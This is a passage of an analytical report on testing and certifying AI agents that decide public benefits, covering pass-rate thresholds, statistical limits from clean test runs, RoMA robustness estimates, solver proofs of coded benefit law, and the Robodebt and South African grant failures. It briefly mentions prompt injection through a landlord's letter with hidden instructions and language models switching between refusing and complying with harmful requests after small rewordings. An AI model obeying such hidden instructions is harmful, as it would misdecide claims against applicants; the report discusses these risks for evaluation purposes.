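Tuan and Sanyal repeated the experiment with two other models writing the scenarios, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 2.5 72B, for a total of 5,400 scenarios. The ontology method again covered more requirements than the persona method, by 11 percentage points with Gemma and 14 with Qwen. But of the three models' ontology suites, Qwen's covered the fewest requirements (30%) and exposed the most faults (56%). Those from the original model, Claude Sonnet 4, covered the most requirements and exposed the fewest faults. A scenario can involve a rule without revealing that an agent gets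 it wrong, so coverage is a poor substitute for measuring how many faults a suite catches.

Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. The paper discloses this and reports the unfavourable results alongside the favourable ones.

### The missed sanctions matches

Simulation can catch errors like those of the Vietnamese bank's agent, which missed two matches against a UN sanctions list during a shadow run. A missed match produces no alert, so staff who look only at the agent's alerts won't see it. In a simulation, the tester can enter a name from the list, knowing that the agent should find it. If the test names include Vietnamese ones with diacritics, the test will expose the faulty conversion rule. These errors matter to the bank because Vietnamese law holds it, not the software vendor, liable for a missed match.

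The housing-benefit agent could have a similar fault. If it dropped the accents from applicants' names before searching the population register, it might find no record of some people and refuse them for lack of proof of residence. Testers could catch this with a few dozen invented applicants, but only if they thought to include names with accents.

The bank case, however, is weak evidence for the framework itself. Tuan and Sanyal give it only a few lines and credit the discovery to "the simulation gate", which they describe elsewhere as a proposed design. They don't say what software the bank was running or which scenario exposed the fault.

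### How an overall pass rate can hide a failure

Suppose that 50 of the housing-benefit agent's 1,000 scenarios concern applicants who live in care homes. If the agent fails all 50 and passes the other 950, its pass rate is exactly 95%, so it still passes the gate.

Giving serious cases more weight helps only partly. If each care-home scenario counts ten times as much as any other, the agent scores 950 out of 1,450 points, or 66%, and is rejected. But an agent that gets one in ten care-home scenarios wrong, failing five of the 50, would score 1,400 points, or 97%, and still be approved.

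A better remedy is to set a separate threshold for each constraint and each group, with stricter ones for more serious errors. The agency could require 100% compliance on giving notice before a payment stops, 99.9% on avoiding wrongful refusals within every group, and 95% on the wording of letters. An agent could then no longer make up for failures in one area with successes in another.

Setting a separate threshold for each group takes many more tests. With fewer than 1,000 scenarios for a group, a single failure breaks a 99.9% threshold, so 20 groups would need at least 20,000 scenarios to allow one failure each. Showing with confidence that the true failure rate is at most 0.1% would take more still. Each added threshold is also another chance to reject a good system. If a system has a 99% chance of clearing each of 20 independent thresholds, it has only an 82% chance of clearing them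 all.

Someone also has to decide how serious each error is. Whether a wrongful refusal is ten or a hundred times worse than a wrongful award is a political question. Using an overall pass rate settles this question without anyone noticing, because it gives every scenario equal weight.

### When one model writes the tests and marks them

Tuan and Sanyal use the same ontology to inform the agent, generate the scenarios and mark the answers. They present this as an advantage, because improving the ontology improves both the agent and its tests. But mistakes in the ontology also affect both.

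For example, the statute might allow disabled applicants an income of up to $2,300, but the ontology might omit this exception. The agent then refuses a disabled applicant whose income is $2,100. The scenario's expected answer is also a refusal, so the judge marks the unlawful decision as a pass. Adding more scenarios from the same ontology would not reveal the problem.

The pilot included several controls against circularity. Tuan and Sanyal drew up the checklist of 125 requirements from statutes and regulations, not from the ontology. They removed 30% of the ontology's rules before the model wrote its scenarios, to see whether the scenarios would cover rules the model had not been given. They also used two other models to write scenarios and checked numerical thresholds with ordinary code.

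These controls are weaker than they look. The same person designed both the ontology and the checklist, so a misunderstanding of the law could appear in both, and the paper itself calls this a "pseudo-control". Claude Sonnet 4 judged all the results, including those for scenarios it had written. Tuan and Sanyal have not yet published separate coverage figures for the rules the model saw and the rules they removed, which would be the most direct evidence on circularity. They plan to bring in outside regulatory experts and use other companies' models as judges.

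Goutagny and colleagues describe an older safeguard that public administrations already use, in which staff write test cases by hand, work out the correct result from the legal text and compare it with the program's output. This is slow and can miss unusual cases, but the expected answers come from the law rather than from the program's model of it. An agency could combine the two methods by using software to generate the scenarios and asking lawyers who haven't seen the ontology to decide a random sample.

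Outside testers could also do this work. In May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit companies that test AI systems, including those used in public services, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Accreditation would help with circularity only if the testers worked out the right answers for themselves, because a tester who ran the agency's scenarios against the agency's ontology would repeat the agency's mistakes.

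### Five scores instead of one

*AI Deployment Authorisation*, by the engineer Daniel Djan Saparning, proposes a licence that depends on five scores from 0 to 100, covering risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Each jurisdiction sets minimum scores for each area of use, and a deployment that falls short on any of the five is normally denied. Even a highly accurate agent would fail if officials couldn't override it. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also clear the minimum.

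Under this proposal the state would choose the thresholds, which the American, Canadian and Australian testing rules leave to agencies. Averages could still hide failures within each score. Discrimination and job losses both count towards the score for third-party effects, so a good result on one could offset a bad result on the other.

Saparning's paper does not specify the tests that would produce the scores, and it reports no trial. It defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, but under its rule a deployment is approved only if the risk score is high enough, which makes sense only if a high score means low risk.

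Like Tuan and Sanyal's certificate, the licence would be signed and would expire. Regulators could also revoke it publicly after a serious incident. Every piece of evidence would get a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. This would expose later tampering, but an audit report that was false when it was filed would still have a valid fingerprint, although Saparning argues that the method would expose fake audits.

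### Has any public body tried such a gate?

Governments have tried parts of this approach, but none of the schemes described here uses a simulation score to block a system that decides about citizens. China comes closest, with a numerical pass mark for public chatbots. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect in November 2025 and supports the registration of services that could influence public opinion. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, including discrimination and violations of privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

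This overall rate has the same weakness as Tuan and Sanyal's. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain as few as 50 on a risk such as ethnic discrimination, and about 25 of those would appear in a sample of 1,000. A chatbot could fail every question on four such risks and still reach 90%. The standard's rules on refusals are more careful because they set two limits. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so it can't pass by refusing everything. For the same reason, a benefits agency could set separate limits on wrongly refused and wrongly awarded claims.

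*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes a Singapore government pilot that tested two public-facing chatbots before launch. Testers wrote 1,600 basic prompts, used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones, and had a language model judge whether the chatbots refused. The pilot, which led to a testing platform called Litmus, measured how the chatbots handled unsafe requests, not whether they would decide a claim correctly.

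Other public bodies evaluate the underlying models. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes a City of Amsterdam tool that compares more than 30 models on quality, bias and efficiency in Dutch. The tool helps officials choose a model, but they still have to test whatever they build with it. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs a platform where agencies can try out models, and NIST, the national standards institute, announced in March 2026 that they would evaluate AI tools before agencies use them. FedScoop asked for details of the scoring and whether the results would be public, but a spokesman did not respond, according to its article *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

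The education department of the Philippines holds systems back from wider use based on judgement, not a score. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two of the department's projects, one that estimates children's body measurements from photographs and one that looks for early learning risks in recordings of children reading. Both worked well enough technically, but neither had gone beyond a limited pilot. The first needed data from more schools, legal arrangements for sharing it and qualified staff to whom schools could refer children. Reviewers of the second wanted safeguards against stigmatising labels and limits on who could see the risk scores.

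Legara and colleagues chose not to combine such conditions into a single score with a threshold. They argue that unresolved legal questions about data may have to stop a project, while a shortage of trained operators may only limit it to a pilot. Simulation would have missed most of these problems because they concerned the institution, not the software.

The United Arab Emirates restricts AI agents by type of decision. In October 2026 its AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, said that no agent may make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). Officials reviewed all government services and excluded about 30% of them because the risk of a mistake was too high. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services* reports that agents in the remaining services must connect to a "control tower"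 that logs and audits their actions, but this monitoring begins only once the agents are in use. Under the livelihood rule, the housing-benefit agent could not decide claims even if it passed every scenario.

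## What can a clean test run or a proof establish?

A clean test run, in which a system makes no mistakes, puts an upper limit on how often the system is likely to fail. That limit can still allow a lot of harm. After 3,000 tests without a mistake, the invented housing-benefit system could make about 1,000 wrong decisions a year. A proof can rule out a failure completely, but it needs exact code and an exact statement of what counts as a failure. Agencies can therefore prove a good deal about coded benefit rules, less about neural networks and very little about language-model agents.

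### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the system decides a share p of all cases wrongly. One randomly chosen test case then has a 1 − p chance of passing, and n independent cases have a (1 − p)^n chance of all passing. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

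The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies the formula to 1,000,000 decisions a year.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong decisions a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 48,700 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that. If the agency tolerates one wrongful refusal in 10,000 decisions, it needs about 30,000 clean tests to support that figure. If one test fails, it needs about 47,000 tests in total, with no other failures.

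The limit on the failure rate is much weaker for small groups. Suppose 2% of applicants live in care homes, and they account for 60 of the 3,000 tests. The limit for them is about 5%, or nearly 1,000 of their 20,000 decisions a year. Almost all the errors that the overall result allows could fall on this one group. To show a failure rate of at most 0.1% in each of 20 groups, the agency would need 3,000 clean tests per group, or 60,000 in total.

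### Comparing error rates between groups

Under the agency's third constraint, the false positive rates of any two listed groups may differ by at most two percentage points. Checking this takes large samples, even if false positive rates are the right thing to compare. Suppose the system wrongly flags 10% of innocent people in one group and 12% in another. In a test with 100 innocent people from each group, the expected numbers of wrong flags are 10 and 12, and chance could easily reverse their order.

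The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power).

The agency can identify innocent people only by investigating, and even Cnaf's 6,000 random checks a year would find too few to compare two groups. In the random sample behind Cnaf's current risk model, 82% of files had no large, lasting overpayment. At that rate, a year's checks would find about 4,900 such households, but the comparison needs 7,600. If one group made up 5% of the caseload, only about 250 of the 4,900 would belong to it, and the agency would detect a two-point gap between the groups about one time in six.

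Finding no significant difference between groups doesn't show that the system meets the constraint, because the sample may be too small. If the true rates were 10% and 11%, the agency would need about 11,600 innocent people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below two points.

### Errors that the judge misses

These calculations assume that the tester recognises every wrong decision. If a language-model judge misses a share m of them, a run that looks clean may contain some, and the upper limit rises to about 3/(n × (1 − m)). With 3,000 tests and a judge that misses 20% of wrong decisions, the limit is 0.125%, or 1,250 wrong decisions a year. If the judge misses half, the limit is 2,000 a year.

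The agreement rates that researchers usually report for such judges, like the figure of just over 80% that Tuan and Sanyal cite, don't show how many errors a judge misses. If 1% of a system's decisions are wrong, a judge that passes everything will agree with a perfect human marker 99% of the time. The agency can measure the miss rate m by planting decisions it knows are wrong. But this measurement has a margin of error. If the judge catches 80 of 100 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 28%.

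### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the tests as independent. Suppose the agency builds its 3,000 cases from 100 templates, changing only the names and amounts, and the agent gets either all of a template's variants right or all of them wrong. The agency then has only 100 independent tests, and the upper limit is 3%. Running the same case 30 times doesn't help much either, because it shows only whether the agent's answer to that case varies.

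The limit of 3/n on the failure rate also requires the agency to draw the test cases at random from the operating domain. Tuan and Sanyal instead generate at least two scenarios for every rule, whether the rule affects half of all applicants or one in a million. Their method is a sensible way to look for faults, but a clean run doesn't support the 3/n limit for the real caseload.

Finally, the system must stay the same during and after testing. If the agency repairs a fault, it needs to test the repaired system on new cases, since the repair may work only for the cases that exposed the fault. A supplier can also get a clean run by chance if it submits enough versions. A system that fails once in 1,000 decisions has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If a supplier submits 20 such versions, each tested on fresh cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a clean run.

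### A failure rate set in advance

American, European, Canadian and Australian rules set no limit on how often a system may fail. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set a maximum probability of failure, and define the range of inputs it applies to, before any testing starts. The developer would then estimate the system's failure rate with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. The system would get a certificate only if the upper bound on that rate was within the limit.

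Levy and Perl compare the authority's choice to a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for mobility. They argue that the choice is political and that developers shouldn't make it. Publishing the limit would also let outsiders repeat the test and challenge the certificate. This part of the proposal could work with any testing method.

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) measures how often small random changes to an input alter a neural network's answer, which is a narrower purpose than estimating wrongful refusals. It starts with one input, such as a photograph of a cat, and creates about 1,000 copies with small random changes. The network gives each copy a confidence score for every possible label. RoMA records each copy's highest score for any label other than the original one, and counts the copy as a failure if that score exceeds a threshold.

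In one example, these scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold was 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 96% of them lie below the threshold, so the estimated failure rate for small changes to this image is about 4%.

RoMA uses the curve because failures are often too rare to count. If none of the 1,000 copies fails, counting alone gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. A bell curve fitted to the same scores can produce a much lower estimate, but its accuracy depends on how well the curve fits.

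Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 images that Levy and Katz tested had normally distributed raw scores. For the others, RoMA applies a Box-Cox transformation, which rescales the scores with a power function, and then checks again whether they follow a normal distribution. If they still don't, RoMA returns no result. It produced an estimate for 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another.

Even a curve that fits the test scores well is weak evidence about very rare failures. On a bell curve, a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the average. A sample of 1,000 scores will rarely contain one that is even four standard deviations above it, so testers can't use the sample to check whether the curve is still accurate at six.

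RoMA deals with the surroundings of a single input. To cover a whole category, *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) averaged RoMA's results over 100 images per category. The scores were between 99.52% and 99.91%, with an error margin of five percentage points. Subtracting that margin from the lowest score leaves a guarantee of only about 94.5%, which holds with high probability and only if the 100 images are representative.

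The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average may stray from the true average. For rare events, the formula gives a much wider margin than necessary. In its standard form, it would require about 150 million cases to estimate the housing-benefit system's failure rate to within one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that such wide margins could lead developers to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough.

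### How accurate are RoMA's estimates?

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an exact method that divides up all possible inputs and calculates the share that fail. On six small artificial networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact answers. Levy and Perl cite this result as evidence that RoMA is accurate enough for safety-critical uses.

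But the six networks failed on between 10% and 95% of inputs, so the comparison doesn't test estimates of rare failures. An error of one percentage point is 100 times the housing-benefit system's tolerated rate of one in 10,000. In four of the six cases, RoMA slightly overestimated the network's reliability. The comparison also included five networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The exact method didn't finish within 24 hours on any of them, so it gave no results to check RoMA's estimates against.

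Levy and colleagues also tried RoMA on two versions of BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters, that classified sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a bell curve for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the test for a bell curve even after the transformation. There were few enough possible typing errors to try them all, and RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact results. But the method provides no formal guarantee when the scores don't follow a bell curve.

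In such cases, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores fit, and stating clearly which inputs the certificate leaves out. For a benefits agency, this could mean certifying the system only for letters without spelling mistakes. The certificate would then not cover people who write poorly or in a second language.

RoMA also needs a fixed list of labels and a confidence score for each. A model that sorts applications into "complete" and "incomplete" can provide these, but an agent that requests documents, calculates an award and writes a letter has no single list of labels to score.

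### A stable decision can still be wrong

Levy and Perl have good reason to worry about instability, because if a benefits system gives different answers on the same facts, at least one of them is wrong. They cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with 5% to 20% of harmful requests after small changes to the wording or format.

A consistent answer can still be wrong, though. If the system rejects an eligible applicant and keeps doing so after every small change to the application, RoMA gives that decision a perfect score. gRoMA starts only from inputs that the network has classified correctly, so its average leaves out the network's ordinary mistakes. The network in the gRoMA experiment misclassified 6.3% of its test images but still scored above 99.5% for stability in every category.

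Sometimes a small change should alter the decision. An applicant with an income of $2,000 qualifies for the invented housing benefit, but one with $2,001 doesn't. A system that gave both the same decision would be stable, but it would misapply the law to one of them.

Levy and Perl don't claim that the certificate covers fairness, explanations or inputs outside the tested range. It also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, such as a landlord's letter with hidden instructions for the agent, because RoMA changes inputs at random.

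### One failure in a billion hours

Levy and Perl take their model from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Testing alone could not establish that rate, because the 3/n rule would require about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

Aviation therefore relies on other evidence as well. DO-178, the standard for airborne software, requires developers to document and trace their work from the requirements to the finished product. Some parts, such as jet engines, fail often enough for manufacturers to measure the average time between failures, which they use to analyse the safety of the whole aircraft, as Levy and Katz explain. A benefits agency that borrowed the one-in-a-billion target without this other work would have no way to show that it had met the target.

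The units also differ. At one wrong decision in a billion, the housing-benefit system would make one mistake every 1,000 years. No ministry needs to promise so low a rate, because a wrongful refusal, unlike a plane crash, can be reversed on appeal. But the reversal may come too late to help someone who has already lost their home.

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an emergency braking system for cars, which they allow at most one failure in a billion hours. They describe the steps but report no measured failure rate. They also compare a failure rate per image with this hourly limit, without saying how many images the camera processes in an hour. They say developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. In its standard form, at the 99% confidence they mention, the inequality would require about 2.3 billion billion images.

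### How a solver proves something about a benefit rule

Coded rules allow much stronger evidence. Suppose the housing-benefit statute sets the award at $400 a month for households with incomes up to $1,000. Above that, the award falls by 30 cents for every extra dollar, and households with more than $2,000 get nothing. The agency wants to be sure that a higher income never leads to a higher award.

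It can use an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or shows that none exist. The agency asks the solver to find a violation: two households that are identical except for their incomes, x and y, where x is at most y but the award for y is higher. The solver then has to deal with these possibilities:

- If y is at most $1,000, both households get $400.
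- If y is between $1,000 and $2,000, the household with income y gets $400 minus 30 cents for each dollar above $1,000. The other household has no more income, so it loses no more than that.
- If y is above $2,000, that household gets nothing, and the other can't get less.

None of these allows a violation, so the solver reports that no such pair exists. This result covers every pair of incomes, including those no tester would have tried, and it needs no confidence level.

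Now suppose parliament adds a $60 supplement for households with incomes between $1,500 and $2,000. The solver finds a counterexample, such as incomes of $1,499 and $1,500. The first household gets $250.30 and the second gets $310. A lawyer then has to decide whether parliament wanted this, perhaps to reward work, or whether someone made a mistake.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) uses the same method in computer security. Its solver searches for a pair of systems in which the one with equal or stronger defences gets a higher rating for how feasible an attack is. If it finds none, strengthening a system's defences can never worsen its rating.

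A proof covers only the condition that the agency wrote down. If a programmer wrongly excluded households with an income of exactly $2,000, those households would get nothing, although the statute gives them $100. The proof that the award never rises with income would still succeed, because that would still be true of the faulty program. If a second team had coded the statute correctly, the agency could ask the solver for an income at which the two programs give different awards, and the solver would return $2,000.

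### What formal methods have found in tax and benefit law

Translating a benefit law into code that a solver can examine takes less work than one might expect. Merigoux (2022), one of the creators of Catala, reported that translating the 106 pages of French housing-benefit rules took 7,000 lines of code and one and a half to two person-months, including 50 hours in which a lawyer and a programmer wrote code together.

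Goutagny and colleagues ran automated tests on this program and found a real conflict in the rules. One rule applies to people who share a flat and another to people who rent a single bedroom, but the law doesn't specify which applies to people who share a bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already found the problem by hand. The authorities considered the case unlikely and gave no interpretation, so the conflict remained unresolved.

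To see what else the tool could find, Goutagny and colleagues planted 20 faults in a restricted version of the program, such as missing or duplicated exceptions. The tool found all 20, in about half a second each on average. By the zero-failure formula, this result is still compatible with a tool that misses up to 14% of such faults. All 20 faults left the program with either no answer or two conflicting ones. A wrong percentage in the code would cause neither, so a person would have to notice the wrong amount. At five minutes per case, a lawyer would need about 15,500 hours to check the tool's 186,390 test cases.

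*Catala* also reports a bug in the official software for French family benefits, which its authors found by coding the law independently. France's income tax program is much larger; the 2018 version has 92,000 lines. *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* gives the tax authority's programming language a precise mathematical meaning, tests it against the authority's published data and presents a prototype that loads the tax calculation into a solver.

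The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky used a solver to study a US tax exemption for people who sell their homes. The law sets one limit for couples and another for each spouse, but doesn't make clear which applies when only one spouse fully qualifies and the couple has to move early. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) describes a couple who could exclude $500,000 of profit under one reading and $375,000 under the other. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, detected the conflict with only one of three prompting strategies. A program in the logic language Prolog detected it reliably, but only after the researchers had encoded both readings. Tax regulations had already settled the question in favour of the lower figure.

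Language models can now do much of the coding. *Law And Order* (2026) presents a system that turned US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The program was correct on every return in a set that accountants had prepared separately, covering 26 forms. The best language model working alone got 66% right. The perfect score is still a clean test run, so the 3/n limit applies even though the program is written in a language designed for proofs.

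Code written by a model also needs a legal check, because a program can have valid syntax and still apply the wrong rate. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that language models translate laws into an extension of Catala and that a solver then check the result. It cites an experiment on French tax law in which 88.8% of the Catala code written by GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, had valid syntax.

### From the proven code to the running system

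A proof about one program doesn't automatically apply to another. *Rules, Computation and Politics* examines how France calculates housing benefits. The researchers had no access to the source code of Cristal, the official software, so they coded the rules themselves. They also interviewed the ministry staff who write the rules. They found that developers make choices that nobody notices, for example by simplifying a rule or leaving part of it out. Even a complete proof about the researchers' version would not show that Cristal pays people correctly. To show that, the agency would have to prove the same thing about Cristal or replace it with the proven code.

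The compiler, the software that turns source code into a running program, can also introduce errors. The software page *package catala*, from Inria, the French research institute that develops Catala, describes the language's compiler as unstable and incomplete. Goutagny and colleagues guarded against one such problem by also running all their test cases through the standard Catala interpreter, and the results agreed. An agency could run the same check on the compiled version it plans to use.

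### How far does proof reach for neural networks?

Some statistical models are as easy to analyse as coded rules. If income appears only once in a logistic regression like Cnaf's and has a negative weight, a higher income always lowers the score when the other inputs stay the same. Anyone can prove this by checking the sign of the weight.

A neural network also performs exact arithmetic, so solvers can analyse it in principle. In many networks, each layer computes weighted sums, and units called neurons replace negative results with zero. The solver has to consider which neurons could be at zero and which could be active, and each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations. In a well-known case that Levy and Perl describe, researchers proved safety properties of a version of ACAS Xu with about 300 neurons.

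Checking such properties is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, and such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, though this depends heavily on the network and on what the agency wants to prove. The solver also needs the network's weights, which an agency may not have if it rents the model.

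Researchers have mostly used these methods to prove that small changes to a particular input don't alter the answer. Such a proof is stronger than RoMA's estimate because it covers every change within the chosen range, including deliberate ones. But it doesn't show that the original answer was right.

### Why proof doesn't yet cover language-model agents

Language models have billions of parameters, far more than these solvers can handle. Even with a faster solver, someone would still have to state the condition mathematically. It's easy to write "a higher income never raises the award" as a formula, but hard to do the same for "the agent correctly understands the landlord's letter", because nobody has a mathematical definition of what every possible letter means.

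Tuan and Sanyal also point out that proofs about neural networks concern the robustness of a single network. An agent works in several steps, so an agency or a bank needs guarantees about the whole process, for instance that the agent never approves a loan above the applicant's permitted level of debt.

The agency can still prove properties of the ordinary code around the agent. If the agent only extracts facts from documents and coded rules calculate the award, the proof that a higher income never raises the award holds for whatever income the agent enters. The agent also can't stop payments without notice if the agency has proved that the code prevents it.

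Such a design limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't prevent wrongful refusals. If the agent misreads an income of $1,200 as $2,100, the system will follow the proven rules and refuse an applicant who should receive $340 a month. The agency could ask an official to confirm the income before every refusal. Otherwise, it would still need about 30,000 clean tests on randomly chosen applications to support a limit of one such refusal in 10,000 decisions.

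## What if the declared constraints are wrong or incomplete?

Tests and proofs compare a system with its declared constraints. If a constraint misstates the law, a system that follows it perfectly will repeat an unlawful decision, and the agency will only grow more confident the longer the system runs without a recorded violation. Australia's Robodebt scheme and South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant used software to apply rules that courts later found unlawful. Constraints can also be incomplete. Some laws use words such as "reasonable" that no fixed test fully captures, and some fairness requirements conflict, so no system can meet them all.

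### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt was a scheme to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme relied on annual income figures from the tax office. The software spread the annual figure evenly over the year and compared it with the income the person had reported while on benefit. If the averaged figure was higher, the agency treated the difference as undeclared income unless the person could show otherwise.

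A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and spend the other 13 fortnights on benefit, truthfully reporting zero income for each. Averaging would spread the annual income of A$26,000 evenly across all 26 fortnights, assigning A$1,000 to each fortnight on benefit.

Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With no income, the person is due the full A$500, but with an income of A$1,000 they would be due only A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although the person owes nothing.

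The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that income averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or roughly A$4,000 each. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

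### A test that every false debt would pass

Suppose a tester had declared that a debt must equal the benefits paid minus the benefits due on average income. For the person above, the tester and the software would both calculate A$5,850, so the case would pass, as would every other case. After a million clean tests, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at three in a million. A solver could even prove that the code always follows the formula. Both results would be correct, but they could not show that the person owed nothing, because they compare the software only with the declared formula.

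A constraint based on the statute would have exposed the fault in this case, because the correct debt under a fortnightly calculation is zero. But the tester would also have needed to choose cases where the two rules give different results. Someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight gets the same result under both. So does someone who stays on benefit all year and alternates between earning A$300 and A$700, because each extra dollar in that range reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The results can differ when people are on benefit for only part of the year, or when their earnings cross the points where the reduction starts or stops.

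Such people weren't rare. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, points out in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual work. Averaging was therefore least reliable for people who worked irregularly, as the government had encouraged.

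### What officials knew before the launch

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 cases a year by hand and asked employers for pay details, according to the inquiry's account in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). They could therefore find out when a person had earned the money. Under Robodebt, claimants largely had to find that evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier.

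In late 2014, before the launch, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that spreading income over a year to calculate a debt might not be consistent with the legislation. The 2015 proposal to ministers nevertheless stated that it needed no change in the law. In 2018 an outside law firm concluded in draft advice that this averaging was unlawful, but the department never had the advice finalised.

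Other lawyers relied on averaging even more heavily in later internal legal advice. They apparently assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income, which could justify a penalty. In a passage published by Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group, the inquiry called this "an extraordinary assumption", because averaging alone couldn't even prove the debt.

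The scheme also received little testing. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department that developed the scheme, was uneasy that the proposal was going forward without testing. Services Australia, the agency that now pays these benefits, says a pilot began in early 2015. But the pilot was the scheme's first stage, which later budgets expanded, and it did not stop the use of averaging.

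A pilot of such a scheme can easily measure the wrong thing. If officials count the debts they raise and the money they recover, averaging will look successful because it produces so many debts. To measure accuracy, they would have to collect payslips for a random sample of cases and recalculate each debt fortnight by fortnight.

Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals had repeatedly rejected such debts in individual cases. Each ruling could cancel one person's debt, but the software kept calculating others the same way.

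### South Africa's poverty grant

Robodebt's formula broke the legislation it was supposed to carry out. In South Africa, the software carried out regulations that a court later found unconstitutional, so even code that followed them exactly would have been unlawful.

The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as emergency support for unemployed adults. It now pays R370 a month to about eight million people. Applicants apply online, and the social security agency, SASSA, checks their bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. Those with more than R624 a month don't qualify. Under regulations from April 2022, the bank check overrode the databases if the two conflicted.

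The stricter rules greatly reduced the number of recipients. *Judgment* (Twala, 2025), the High Court ruling on the grant, reports that between March and April 2022 applications fell from over 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Nobody in the case disputed that the rules had caused the drop. One of them lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, but the government later raised it to R624 when it settled another lawsuit.

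Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, argued in court that the bank checks could not distinguish income from other payments. Suppose an applicant's sister sends R700 to help pay for a funeral. A rule that counts every deposit would treat this as income and refuse the grant. The organisations also argued that the checks counted money twice when one member of a household passed it to another. Appeals could not properly correct such errors because applicants weren't allowed to submit new evidence. The government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

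In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled that several of the regulations were unconstitutional and invalid. He ruled that gifts and one-off payments must not count towards the income limit, according to allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold*. He also ruled against the online-only application system and the bank and database checks. According to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026), he found that officials had kept spending within budget by using procedural barriers to reduce uptake among eligible people.

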